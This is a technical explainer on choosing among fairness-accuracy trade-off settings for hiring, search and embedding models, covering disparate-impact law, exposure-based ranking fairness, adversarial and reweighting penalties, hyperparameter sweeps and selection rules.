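In hiring, the usual legal measure is the selection-rate ratio, which is the share of one group's applicants that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first US law to regulate automated hiring tools, according to the city Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). It requires a bias audit of certain tools, and the auditor reports these ratios. The city sets no minimum ratio, so a low ratio is not in itself a violation.

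The law was still in force in late 2026. In November the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has gained money and staff and now has a research division (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

Federal law is less settled. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers practices with a disparate impact, which exclude one group more than another, even unintentionally. Burrows (2026), who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the law, explains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that Title VII forbids only unjustified disparate impact. An employer may use a requirement that is truly job-related if no less discriminatory alternative exists.

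This makes the table of candidate settings legally interesting, because every row is a possible alternative. Take three invented settings for a hiring tool:

| Setting | Accuracy | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.840 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.838 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.815 | 0.95 |

An employer that chooses by overall accuracy deploys A, and then has evidence in its files that B would have been almost as accurate and less discriminatory.

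How close an alternative has to be is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes three limits the office proposed: employers would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose; plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity; and any alternative plaintiffs suggest would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well. Under the third limit, C clearly fails, and B passes only if its difference of 0.002 is noise.

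Burrows rejects the opinion's premise and points out that the law protects workers of every race and sex. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Courts don't have to follow the opinion, and Title VII has not changed. But federal enforcement is disappearing. The EEOC is close to withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In August, Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

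The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On October 29, Rouzer (2026) announced a lawsuit against the change on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The change faces at least two suits (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

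The European Union's AI Act treats hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses, but the rules for them apply only from December 2, 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products follow on August 2, 2028. Companies that conform to official European standards will be presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists one such standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as still in development. Engineers therefore don't yet have an official European fairness measure for hiring tools.

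Whatever happens to the law, the selection-rate ratio is a weak criterion on its own. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants from M and 35% from N, a ratio of 0.70. If it tightens its terms for M until it approves only 43.75%, the ratio rises to 0.80, a common threshold, but nobody from N gets an extra loan. An employer with a fixed number of posts is less able to do this, since a post that one applicant loses goes to another. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool selects the right people. A lender could equalise the rates by approving applicants from N at random, and some would then take on debts they cannot repay.

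A better procedure is to keep the settings whose accuracy is not measurably below the best, then choose the one with the highest ratio. In the invented table, this selects B if the 0.002 difference in accuracy is within the noise. Before deploying the chosen setting, the engineer should check what share of qualified applicants the tool rejects in each group.

### Image and document search

Search affects both the person searching and the people or items in the results. A shopper wants a relevant product near the top, while a seller mostly wants shoppers to see the product. Recall@1 for a group covers only the shopper's interest, because it divides the queries into groups but not the gallery.

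Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, define the second interest as exposure. They start from position bias $v_j$, the fraction of users who look at position $j$ in the results. If a system orders results by a possibly random policy $\pi$, and $r(d)$ is the position of item $d$ in ranking $r$, the exposure of $d$ is the attention it can expect:

$$\text{Exposure}(d \mid \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi}\big[v_{r(d)}\big].$$

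They then compare exposure with merit, which is some function of the item's relevance. A group gets too much exposure if its ratio of average exposure to average merit is higher than that of a group with lower merit.

In their example, an employer searches among ten job candidates. Five men each have a 0.89 probability of being relevant, and five women each have 0.88. Sorting by relevance is best for the employer and puts all the men above all the women. To put numbers on the effect, assume that attention falls with position as $1/\log_2(1+j)$, a common assumption in search research, and score the ranking for the employer by adding up relevance times attention:

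| Ordering | Exposure per man | Exposure per woman | Score for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men always first | 0.590 | 0.319 | 4.028 |
| Coin toss decides which group comes first | 0.454 | 0.454 | 4.021 |

When the men are always ranked first, each man gets on average 85% more exposure than each woman, although the men are only about 1% more relevant. The coin toss removes the difference in exposure and lowers the employer's score by less than 0.2%. An engineer who looked only at the employer's score would see almost no difference between the two systems.

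The reverse failure is just as easy to produce. If each group contains equal numbers of strong and weak candidates, the groups have the same average merit, and a random order gives them the same average exposure. The group measure then shows no disparity, even though the employer sees weak candidates at the top as often as strong ones.

Choosing a setting can only partly fix unequal exposure. A single trained embedding returns the same order each time the employer repeats the query, so the same candidate always comes first. Singh and Joachims use random rankings because these can divide attention between near-equal candidates in any proportion. Even then, exposure sometimes can't be exactly proportional to merit. If one item is relevant and the rest are almost irrelevant, the rest must still be ranked and will get more attention than they merit. Singh and Joachims therefore penalise only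 excess exposure for the items with more merit.

Fairness measures for search can also conflict with one another. Li, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization*, trained a text search model with a fairness penalty and tried five weights for it, from 0.1 to 10. One measure compares how reliably the model ranks the right passage above the others when that passage uses mostly male words versus mostly female words. Another measures how far the top five results lean towards male or female words, regardless of which passage is right. With one version of the penalty, the difference in ranking accuracy fell from 0.043 to 0.034, but the lean of the top five results rose from 0.016 to 0.033, and Recall@10 dropped from 0.429 to 0.381.

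A second version of the penalty improved both fairness measures, but Recall@10 fell further, to 0.365. The final evaluation used 126 queries, so the difference between 0.429 and 0.381 amounts to about six queries. The conflict between the two fairness measures still matters, because a search company that reported only the first would have announced an improvement while its results pages became more lopsided.

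The engineer also has to decide whether exposure is good or bad for the people shown. Job applicants and sellers want it. In a police search, people who aren't the suspect are better off not appearing, so the better measure is the number of wrong appearances per person in each group. For a collection of bird photographs, the engineer doesn't need to measure exposure and can concentrate on retrieval quality.

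### An embedding released for unknown uses

Sometimes the engineer publishes the embedding network and other people build systems on it. The engineer then doesn't know which thresholds or classes those systems will use, and often doesn't know which groups they will serve. Dullerud and colleagues found that unfairness in an embedding carried over to classifiers trained on top of it, even when the classifiers' training data were balanced. Later users may therefore be unable to repair a bad choice by the engineer.

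The overall score is particularly unsuitable here, because it depends on a mix of groups that the engineer cannot know. Take the four invented settings again, and suppose that one later user serves a population that is 90% M and another serves one that is 20% M. Their overall scores would be:

| Setting | 90% M | 20% M | Largest shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 0.744 | 0.068 |
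| 2 | 0.888 | 0.804 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.854 | 0.812 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.159 |

Setting 1 is best for the first user and setting 3 for the second, but setting 2 is never more than 0.010 below the best. This is a good reason to minimise the largest shortfall, even for an engineer who has no view about fairness between groups. If every mix of groups is possible, the largest shortfall always occurs when one group makes up the whole population. Minimising it then means minimising the larger of the two groups' shortfalls, which again leads to setting 2.

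This works only for groups that the engineer has labelled and tasks that resemble the test. The uniformity measure $U_{\mathrm{KL}}$ needs no class labels and gives some indirect evidence about unfamiliar classes. It is probably most useful to publish each group's scores for every candidate, with the number of images behind each score, so that later users can apply their own criterion. If the engineer can also afford to host two or three of the networks, a user with an unusual population doesn't have to accept the compromise.

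Fairness methods that remove information about a sensitive attribute carry an extra risk when an embedding will be reused. A dermatology model may need skin tone to interpret a lesion correctly, and a later user cannot restore what training removed. An engineer who chose the setting that keeps the least information about skin tone would make the embedding worse for that user, and the original test would not show the loss.

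### A good score on the wrong objective

None of these criteria tests whether the model has the right task. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, object that a system can therefore be certified as fair when it should have had a different purpose. Their main example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. According to the 2019 study that exposed the problem, a closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

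Choosing a different setting would not have fixed this, because every setting in the table would still have produced a model that predicted costs. The one with the smallest gap would have predicted costs equally well for both groups. Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for the risk that a political choice about what to predict is presented to the public with the authority of an audit.

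The objection also applies to face search. If the police use a system to identify people at protests, raising the worst-group score makes the group it recognizes least accurately easier to track. Members of that group may reasonably prefer the less accurate model, or no system.

In the health care case, the researchers found the fault by comparing the groups on illness as well as cost. An engineer can do the same by scoring every setting against a second outcome that is closer to the real purpose, even if only a small sample has that label. If the ranking of the settings changes, or a large gap appears, the original target is suspect. Group scores can also be grounds for rejecting a system, because a model that fails one group at its stated task is unacceptable for that group even if the task is legitimate. But people can't use these scores to decide whether the task itself is legitimate.

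### Who decides, and how to ask the people affected

The engineer knows which trade-offs are possible, but has no special authority over how much one group should lose for another's benefit. The organisation that deploys the system answers for the harm, so someone there who can refuse deployment should approve the criterion in writing. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered. They also want affected communities to have influence before deployment and a way to challenge decisions afterwards. The AI Act encourages such participation only "where appropriate".

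People can show how they weigh the gap by choosing between two concrete results, an approach researchers call metric elicitation. Each choice gives some information about that person's $\mu$, the penalty on the gap. Asking directly whether they prefer a low gap or a high worst-group score is a harder question and unlikely to help, because few people will have thought about it in those terms.

Suppose again that M makes up 90% of cases. The engineer might begin with this pair:

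| Model | Successful searches for M | Successful searches for N | Overall score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0% | 78.0% | 0.888 | 0.12 |
| Second | 84.5% | 82.5% | 0.843 | 0.02 |

The second model has an overall score 0.045 lower and a gap 0.10 smaller, so someone who prefers it has a $\mu$ above 0.45, and someone who prefers the first has a $\mu$ below 0.45. The next pair of models tests the midpoint of the remaining range. If $\mu$ lies between 0 and 0.9, five answers narrow it to a range of about 0.03. Because the scores are invented, the engineer can do this before training any models.

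The wording of the questions can change the answers, so respondents should see each trade-off in both percentages and counts. In percentages, M loses 5.5 points and N gains 4.5, which sounds fairly even. In 1,000 searches, that is about 50 more failures for M and four or five fewer for N. The engineer should also repeat some questions from a different starting point, because a person who cares mainly about a minimum standard won't have one constant $\mu$. One pair should include a model that is worse for both groups but more equal, like setting 4 against setting 3. Someone who chooses that model accepts levelling down, and a criterion with $\mu$ no higher than $p$ would misrepresent their view.

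The choice of respondents matters as much as the choice of questions. A sample that matches the population would be 90% M, so a majority vote could ignore N entirely. It is better to report each group's answers separately and to include people who appear in the gallery but never search it. The groups may give different answers and still favour the same setting. For example, if the typical $\mu$ is 0.15 among M's respondents and 0.50 among N's, both values fall in the range where setting 2 is best. If N's typical value were 0.70, N's respondents would want setting 3, and the organisation would have to choose between the two settings and give its reasons.

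## Producing the candidate settings

The engineer can only choose among settings for which a trained model exists. If all the candidates have nearly the same balance of accuracy and fairness, even a well-chosen criterion can do little to improve that balance. The trade-off hyperparameter changes the balance, but it means something different in each method.

### An adversarial penalty, step by step

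An adversarial penalty adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to read the sensitive attribute from the embedding. Training alternates between two steps. First, the adversary guesses the group of each image in a batch and adjusts its weights to guess better. Then the embedding network adjusts its own weights to do its task well and make the adversary fail. With $\phi$ for the embedding network and $\psi$ for the adversary, the objective is

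$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\psi}\;\big[L_{\text{task}}(\phi) - \lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}(\phi,\psi)\big].$$

The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is small when images of the same class lie close together and images of different classes lie further apart. The adversary's loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the adversary predicts the groups correctly and confidently. The weight $\lambda$ is the trade-off hyperparameter.

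At $\lambda = 0$ the second term disappears, which leaves plain training. At moderate values, the embedding network discards information about the group where doing so barely harms the task, such as a background that is more common in one group's photographs. At very large values, the task has little influence on training, and the easiest way to defeat every adversary is to map all images to the same point. Retrieval is then random and equally bad for all groups.

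Whether a value of $\lambda$ is large depends on the data. If 90% of images show group M and 10% group N, an adversary that uses only these shares to predict the group has a cross-entropy loss of 0.325. A fully trained adversary never does worse than this, so hiding the groups lowers the embedding network's total loss by at most $0.325\lambda$, and at the optimum its task loss rises by no more than that amount. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the limit is about 0.03, or 0.07 if the two groups are of equal size. Whether such a rise is large depends on the scale of the task loss, so a value of $\lambda$ copied from another dataset or loss function is a poor guide.

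In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) tried four weights on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and sex is the sensitive attribute. The separate error rates for men and women below are calculated from the sums and differences in the paper.

| λ | Overall error | Men's error | Women's error | Difference in error | Difference in positive predictions |
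|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.157 | 0.195 | 0.080 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.197 | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.201 | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.236 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

The penalty brings the model close to demographic parity, meaning that it predicts a high income for nearly equal shares of men and women. But no value of $\lambda$ lowers the error for either sex. The gap in error between them shrinks slightly, mostly because predictions for women get worse, and with about 15,000 test cases the change could be noise. An engineer choosing by overall or worst-group accuracy would keep plain training, while one choosing by the subgroup gap would set $\lambda$ to 1 or 5.

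### Other penalties, projection and reweighting

A statistical-independence penalty directly measures how much the model's output depends on the group, so it needs no second network. In *You Only Debias Once*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a simple version for classifiers: the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions, multiplied by a weight. For embeddings, the engineer could penalise the distance between the groups' average positions. PARADE, the method that Dullerud and colleagues apply to birds and faces, similarly weights a term that partly decorrelates the class embedding from an embedding of the sensitive attribute.

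Comparing averages can miss differences between groups. If M's embeddings lie at −1 and 1 on a line and N's at −3 and 3, both averages are zero and so is the penalty, although the groups are easy to tell apart. The averages are also noisy for rare groups. For example, a batch of 128 LFW training images contains about two photographs of Indian people.

Neither kind of penalty directly targets the performance gap. A count of correct answers has no useful gradient, so a network cannot train on it directly. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, therefore built a differentiable substitute for the accuracy gap between groups. They cite a model trained only for overall accuracy that correctly classified 90.4% of posts by White authors and 84.5% of posts by African American authors.

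Iterative null-space projection starts from finished embeddings. The engineer trains a linear classifier to predict the sensitive attribute and takes its weight vector $w$, which points in a direction that separates the groups. Each embedding $x$ then loses its component in that direction:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

The engineer trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the procedure. The number of rounds controls the trade-off. Zero rounds leave the model unchanged. With two groups, each round removes one dimension, so ten rounds reduce 128 dimensions to 118. Thirty rounds give thirty candidates without retraining the network. The procedure misses any pattern a linear classifier cannot find, such as the one in the example above, where no single threshold separates the groups.

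Reweighting makes mistakes on small groups count more during training, without removing any information from the data. Commonly, each image gets a weight proportional to $n_g^{-a}$, where $n_g$ is the size of its group and $a$ sets the strength of the reweighting. With a 90/10 split, $a = 0$ is plain training. At $a = 0.5$, each image from N counts three times as much as one from M, and at $a = 1$ it counts nine times as much, which gives the groups equal influence. Like plain training, reweighting in theory never rewards levelling down. Its main danger is overfitting. At $a = 1$ on LFW, each photograph of an Indian person would count about fifty times as much as one of a White person, so a few mislabelled photographs could strongly affect the whole model.

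### Why a larger value can give a less fair model

An adversary penalises only the group information it can detect. If it learns too slowly, the embedding network can lower the adversary's accuracy without removing group information that another classifier could detect. Raising $\lambda$ may make this worse, because the embeddings then change faster than the adversary can adapt. A good check is to freeze the embeddings and train a new classifier to predict the group from them.

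In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) chose their weights using an easier check, which was that the adversary did no better than guessing from the groups' shares alone. This rules out values of $\lambda$ that are too small to matter, but an adversary that failed to learn would also pass.

Adversarial training can also fail to produce a useful model. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) gave an adversarial method 100 tuning attempts on the Adult data and required the shares of positive predictions for men and women to differ by at most 0.1. The best model that met this limit had a validation error of 0.237, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

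Even when training is stable, the penalty can remove information that the task needs. In Zhao and Gordon's table, raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 50 barely changes the difference in positive predictions, but raises the overall error from 0.166 to 0.201 and slightly widens the difference in error.

The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each step. The penalty's gradient grows with $\lambda$, so with a simple optimiser a larger $\lambda$ means larger steps, and training may diverge. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps the steps at a similar size, so the task loss contributes less to each step as $\lambda$ grows. A learning rate that suits $\lambda = 1$ may therefore be wrong for $\lambda = 10$, and the results of a sweep with a single learning rate partly reflect this mismatch.

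Ordinary hyperparameters affect fairness even without a fairness penalty. Perrone and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered most for the difference in positive predictions between groups in neural networks, maximum tree depth in random forests, and the strength of regularisation in linear models. Regularisation keeps weights small to limit overfitting, and they suspect that a strongly regularised model is less able to tell the groups apart. At the extreme, such a model gives everyone the same prediction, which satisfies several fairness measures but makes the model useless.

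Stopping time matters because the scores change during a run. Jones and colleagues stopped when the worst-group AUC had not improved for five epochs (passes through the training data). Stopping on overall AUC could have produced a different model from the same run. The engineer should record the stopping rule as part of the setting and match it to the criterion.

### A lower bound on the errors

Zhao and Gordon proved that demographic parity has a minimum price when the groups' base rates differ. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose correct label is positive. For two groups and a yes-or-no label,

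$$\text{Err}_M + \text{Err}_N \;\ge\; \Delta_{\text{BR}} - \Delta_{\text{DP}}.$$

The left side is the joint error, the sum of the two groups' error rates. $\Delta_{\text{BR}}$ is the difference between the groups' base rates, and $\Delta_{\text{DP}}$ is the difference between their shares of positive predictions.

In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn at least $50,000, so $\Delta_{\text{BR}}$ is 0.197. Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for the same share $r$ of men and women. Its error rate is then at least $|0.310 - r|$ for men and at least $|r - 0.113|$ for women. These bounds add up to at least 0.197 for any $r$, so one sex has an error rate of at least 9.8%.

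The bound is well below the errors in the experiment. At $\lambda = 50$ it requires a joint error of at least 0.169, and the model's was 0.360. Plain training already gave a joint error of 0.275, which is above the bound's minimum for perfect parity. The bound therefore doesn't explain why these models lost accuracy, and it doesn't rule out a model with equal shares of positive predictions and a much lower joint error.

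For face search, the same reasoning gives a much stricter limit. Suppose no adversary can tell the embeddings of men and women apart better than chance, so the two groups' embeddings have identical distributions. The system then returns a photograph of a man for the same share $q$ of queries showing men and queries showing women. At least $q$ of the queries showing women fail, and at least $1 - q$ of those showing men. Recall@1 for men and Recall@1 for women therefore add up to at most 1, and if they are equal, neither can exceed 50%. A person's identity determines their group, so an embedding with no information about the group cannot identify people properly, and the engineer can only aim to remove part of that information.

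More encouragingly, Zhao and Gordon also show that the gap between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of three terms: the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' representations, and the disagreement between the best prediction rules for each group. The penalty reduces only the distance between representations. They attribute the small change in the error gap on Adult to the other two terms.

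### When fair representations can beat plain training

Jones and colleagues ask when removing group information can make predictions more accurate. They divide an image's features into those caused by the condition to be predicted and those caused by the sensitive attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the surrounding skin colour. They call data unbiased if the features caused by the sensitive attribute add nothing to the prediction once the others are known.

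They want a fair representation to be both effective and harmless. It is effective if it removes group information that plain training would have kept. Plain training keeps such information only if it helps on the training data, so effectiveness requires biased training data. A representation is harmless if it loses nothing useful for predicting the test labels, which requires unbiased test data. If training and test data come from the same distribution, no representation can be both effective and harmless.

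The proof assumes that plain training uses all the relevant information and ignores the rest. This can fail when there is little data, and Jones and colleagues accept that removing group information might then help by limiting overfitting, although they doubt that this matters much for large modern models. The effect may matter more for a group with a handful of photographs. The proof also doesn't directly cover retrieval of classes that were absent from training, because the test data then differ from the training data by design.

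Their experiments used five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and eye images, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. For each combination, they compared plain training with two adversarial methods on the original data and three biased versions. They ran every setup with five random seeds, for 660 training runs in total. To create the biased versions, they took half of the ill patients in one group and either blurred their images, removed them from the data, or labelled them healthy. They left the test data unaltered.

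When the training data were also unaltered, the main adversarial method was about as accurate as plain training, or less accurate, for both groups in all eleven combinations. With biased training data, it helped the disadvantaged group mainly in the blurred version, and only where a classifier could easily detect the sensitive attribute in the images. Where the attribute was hard to detect, the method made predictions substantially worse for both groups, probably because the network could not remove faint traces of the attribute without also removing signs of disease.

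The comparison is weakened by its choice of $\lambda$. After a tuning phase, Jones and colleagues fixed one weight for each adversarial method, 1.0 for the main one, and used it on every dataset. A separate sweep for each dataset might have found smaller values that did less damage. The artificial biases may also be simpler than real ones. Still, the results suggest that training a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the images is a quick test to run before any sweep. If the classifier does little better than chance, an adversarial penalty is unlikely to help.

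### Designing the sweep

A good first round uses zero and a few widely spaced values, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. In Zhao and Gordon's sweep, nearly all the change in positive predictions happened between 0.1 and 5. Five evenly spaced values from 0 to 50 would have jumped from 0 to 12.5 and missed that range. After the first round, the engineer can add values wherever the scores change quickly.

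*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) also warns against even spacing, here of a weight between 0 and 1, because the resulting models often bunch together on the plot. It recommends standardising the accuracy and fairness terms first, so that the weight reflects the user's preference instead of the terms' units. It pools candidates from several random splits of the data, so that the frontier depends less on one lucky split.

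The learning rate, regularisation and stopping time should vary along with $\lambda$. Thirty random combinations of $\lambda$ and learning rate test thirty values of each, which is usually more efficient than a thirty-run grid of six values of $\lambda$ and five learning rates. The engineer should draw both the learning rate and $\lambda$ on a logarithmic scale, so that values between 0.01 and 0.1 are as likely as values between 1 and 10.

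The candidates should include models trained without a fairness term, and these need tuning too. In *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) trained thousands of such models on the Adult data. One was 0.8% less accurate than the most accurate model but scored 44.8% higher on fairness. A researcher who compared a tuned fairness method with a single run of plain training could easily credit the method with an improvement that comes from ordinary tuning.

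The engineer's table, with thirty fairness runs and one plain run, has this problem. It may still contain a good model, but it cannot show whether the fairness method was worth using. That comparison requires giving each method the same amount of computation. Computing time measures this better than the number of runs, because each run takes longer with an adversary.

### Letting an algorithm search

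A search algorithm uses earlier results to decide which settings deserve more computing time. Fairband, the method that Cruz and colleagues propose, ranks settings by

$$\alpha \cdot \text{accuracy} + (1 - \alpha)\cdot \text{fairness}.$$

It begins by training 81 random settings on 1.2% of the training data. The best 27 continue with 3.7% of the data, the best nine with 11%, the best three with 33%, and the winner with all of it. Further rounds start with fewer settings and more data, in case good settings look bad early on. This is a danger for rare groups, because if a group makes up 1.7% of 10,000 images, a 1.2% slice contains about two of that group's images.

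Cruz and colleagues compared Fairband on four datasets with Hyperband, which is the same kind of search without the fairness term. Both methods had the same budget. The figures are test results averaged over 15 runs. The predictive score is recall for the fraud data and precision for the rest. A fairness score of 100 means the groups have equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, depending on the task.

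| Task | Predictive score, Hyperband | Predictive score, Fairband | Fairness, Hyperband | Fairness, Fairband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School projects at risk of underfunding | 53.4 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 87.3 |
| Low income (Adult) | 99.4 | 90.1 | 53.3 | 93.9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 82.6 | 79.2 | 24.1 | 41.6 |
| Bank account fraud | 69.0 | 62.6 | 43.9 | 74.9 |

On average, fairness rose by 92.9% and the predictive score fell by 7.3%. These percentages slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the fairness scores started low. In absolute terms, fairness rose by 35.4 points and the predictive score fell by 5.6 points. On COMPAS, the smallest dataset, Fairband's fairness score was 97.0 on the validation data and only 41.6 on the test data.

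These results come from a version of Fairband that sets $\alpha$ automatically. If the models tried so far average 0.3 on fairness and 0.6 on accuracy, its formula gives $\alpha = 0.35$, which puts more weight on fairness. The automatic setting is convenient for exploring, but it makes the weight depend on which models the search has tried. An engineer who has a written criterion should use it for the final choice.

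In a follow-up on bank fraud, *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) report a 111% rise in fairness with a 6% fall in recall. They estimate that the bank would wrongly reject 411 fewer older applicants a month. They also added a dedicated bias-reduction method to the search, but the search always selected ordinary boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The comparison somewhat favours the boosted trees because the bias-reduction method could use only single decision trees.

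Perrone and colleagues search under a fixed limit on unfairness. Their method builds two statistical models from the results so far, one predicting the accuracy of untried settings and the other their unfairness. It scores each setting by multiplying the expected improvement in accuracy by the probability of meeting the limit, then tries the setting with the highest score. On Adult, with a limit of 0.05 on the difference in positive predictions, it found a good fair model five times faster than random search. In an example run, a search for accuracy alone never found a model within the limit.

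With a looser limit of 0.1, they used the search to tune a linear model that had no fairness term. Its validation error on Adult was 0.175, compared with 0.237 for the adversarial method and 0.164 for a method that builds the fairness constraint into training. Searching under a fixed limit is efficient when the engineer already knows the limit. If the limit might change, searching the whole frontier is more useful but takes more compute.

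### Training once for many trade-offs

Some recent methods produce many settings from one training run. Navon (2020), in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, uses a hypernetwork, which takes a preference vector, such as 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for fairness, and outputs the weights of another network. After training, the user enters a preference and gets a matching model. Learning the whole frontier takes roughly as long as learning one point. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) also uses preference vectors. It covers organisations that train together without pooling their data, and uses the vectors because each organisation can have a different frontier.

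Han, Chen and colleagues train two sets of weights, $\omega_1$ for accuracy and $\omega_2$ for fairness, and use the mixture $(1-\alpha)\,\omega_1 + \alpha\,\omega_2$. For each training batch, they draw a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and multiply the fairness penalty by it, so that each mixture is trained for its own trade-off. Training took 36% longer on average than for one ordinary model and needed twice the memory. On most of their datasets, the resulting frontier was about as good as one from 20 separately trained models.

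Cofair, introduced in *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026), does this for recommender systems, which also rely on embeddings. All fairness levels share one layer, and each level adds a small module. An adversary is trained to predict the user's gender from the embeddings, and a further penalty applies whenever a user's gender is easier to predict at a stricter level than at the one before. On a film dataset, the difference between the recommendations shown to men and women fell steadily over five levels, from 0.271 to 0.189, while ranking quality fell from 0.202 to 0.191. Cofair had the best trade-offs in 15 of 16 comparisons with methods that needed retraining for each level.

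The savings in training time vary. Multiplying the reported time per epoch by the number of epochs gives a total of about 36 seconds for Cofair on the film data with the simpler of two recommenders, compared with 135 seconds for the fastest competitor. On a larger music dataset with the other recommender, Cofair took about 990 seconds and one competitor took about 620.

Image search benefits less than classification from switching levels after training, because the engineer must re-embed the whole gallery after every switch. All the levels also come from one run with one learning rate, so a bad run spoils every candidate.

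A learned frontier also depends on the method that produced it. In the 2022 version of the paper on toxic speech, Gupta and colleagues started two hypernetwork methods from the same weights and got visibly different frontiers. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* argues more generally that fairness methods are imperfect, so the curves they produce don't show the best achievable trade-off. If halving the gap lowers accuracy by three points among the candidates, a better method might halve it with a smaller loss.

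## Rules for picking one setting

An engineer with a written criterion still needs a selection rule, a procedure for choosing one setting from validation scores. Most rules contain a number that the criterion doesn't specify, such as how much accuracy the engineer may give up, and a small change in that number can change which setting is chosen.

Write $O$ for the overall score, $G$ for the absolute value of the gap and $W$ for the worst-group score. In the four-setting example, the overall scores are 0.898, 0.888, 0.854 and 0.739, and the gaps are 0.22, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.01. The common rules then give these choices:

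| Rule | Formula | Setting chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Highest overall score | largest $O$ | 1 |
| Smallest gap | smallest $G$ | 4 |
| Highest worst-group score | largest $W$ | 3 |
| Smallest gap above an accuracy floor | smallest $G$ with $O \ge \tau\,O_{\text{ref}}$ | 3 if τ = 0.95, 2 if τ = 0.97 |
| Highest overall score under a gap limit | largest $O$ with $G \le c$ | 2 if c = 0.15, 3 if c = 0.10, 4 if c = 0.05 |
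| Weighted sum | largest $O - \mu G$ | changes at μ = 0.10, 0.57 and 2.3 |
| Distance to the optimum (DTO) | smallest distance to an ideal point | 3 if the ideal is (1, 1) |
| Equity-scaled score | largest $O / (1 + G)$ | 3 |
| Inspection of the frontier | none | depends on who looks |

### Ranking by a single score

The default in most machine learning is to choose the setting with the highest overall score. This score uses every validation case, so it is less noisy than a score for one small group. It suits applications where only the number of correct answers matters. However, a small group has little effect on it, as the comparison of settings 1 and 2 showed.

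Some researchers choose the model with the lowest validation loss instead. Han and colleagues, who list the selection rules used in earlier work on fairness, point out that neither version explicitly considers fairness. If the loss includes a fairness penalty that is never negative, comparing its total across values of $\lambda$ is a mistake, because a larger $\lambda$ normally raises the total. The engineer would end up with $\lambda = 0$ regardless of the effect on the groups.

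Choosing the setting with the smallest subgroup gap is simple to explain, and it may match what a regulator asks for. But *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) warns that choosing the penalty weight on fairness alone can lead to a model that predicts the same value for everyone. This rule therefore needs a second condition to exclude such models.

One rule is to pick the model with the highest worst-group score. Making only the better-served group do worse never raises this score. Zong and colleagues use a version called minimax Pareto selection. They first remove every model that another one dominates on the groups' AUC values, then pick the remaining model with the best AUC for the worst-served group.

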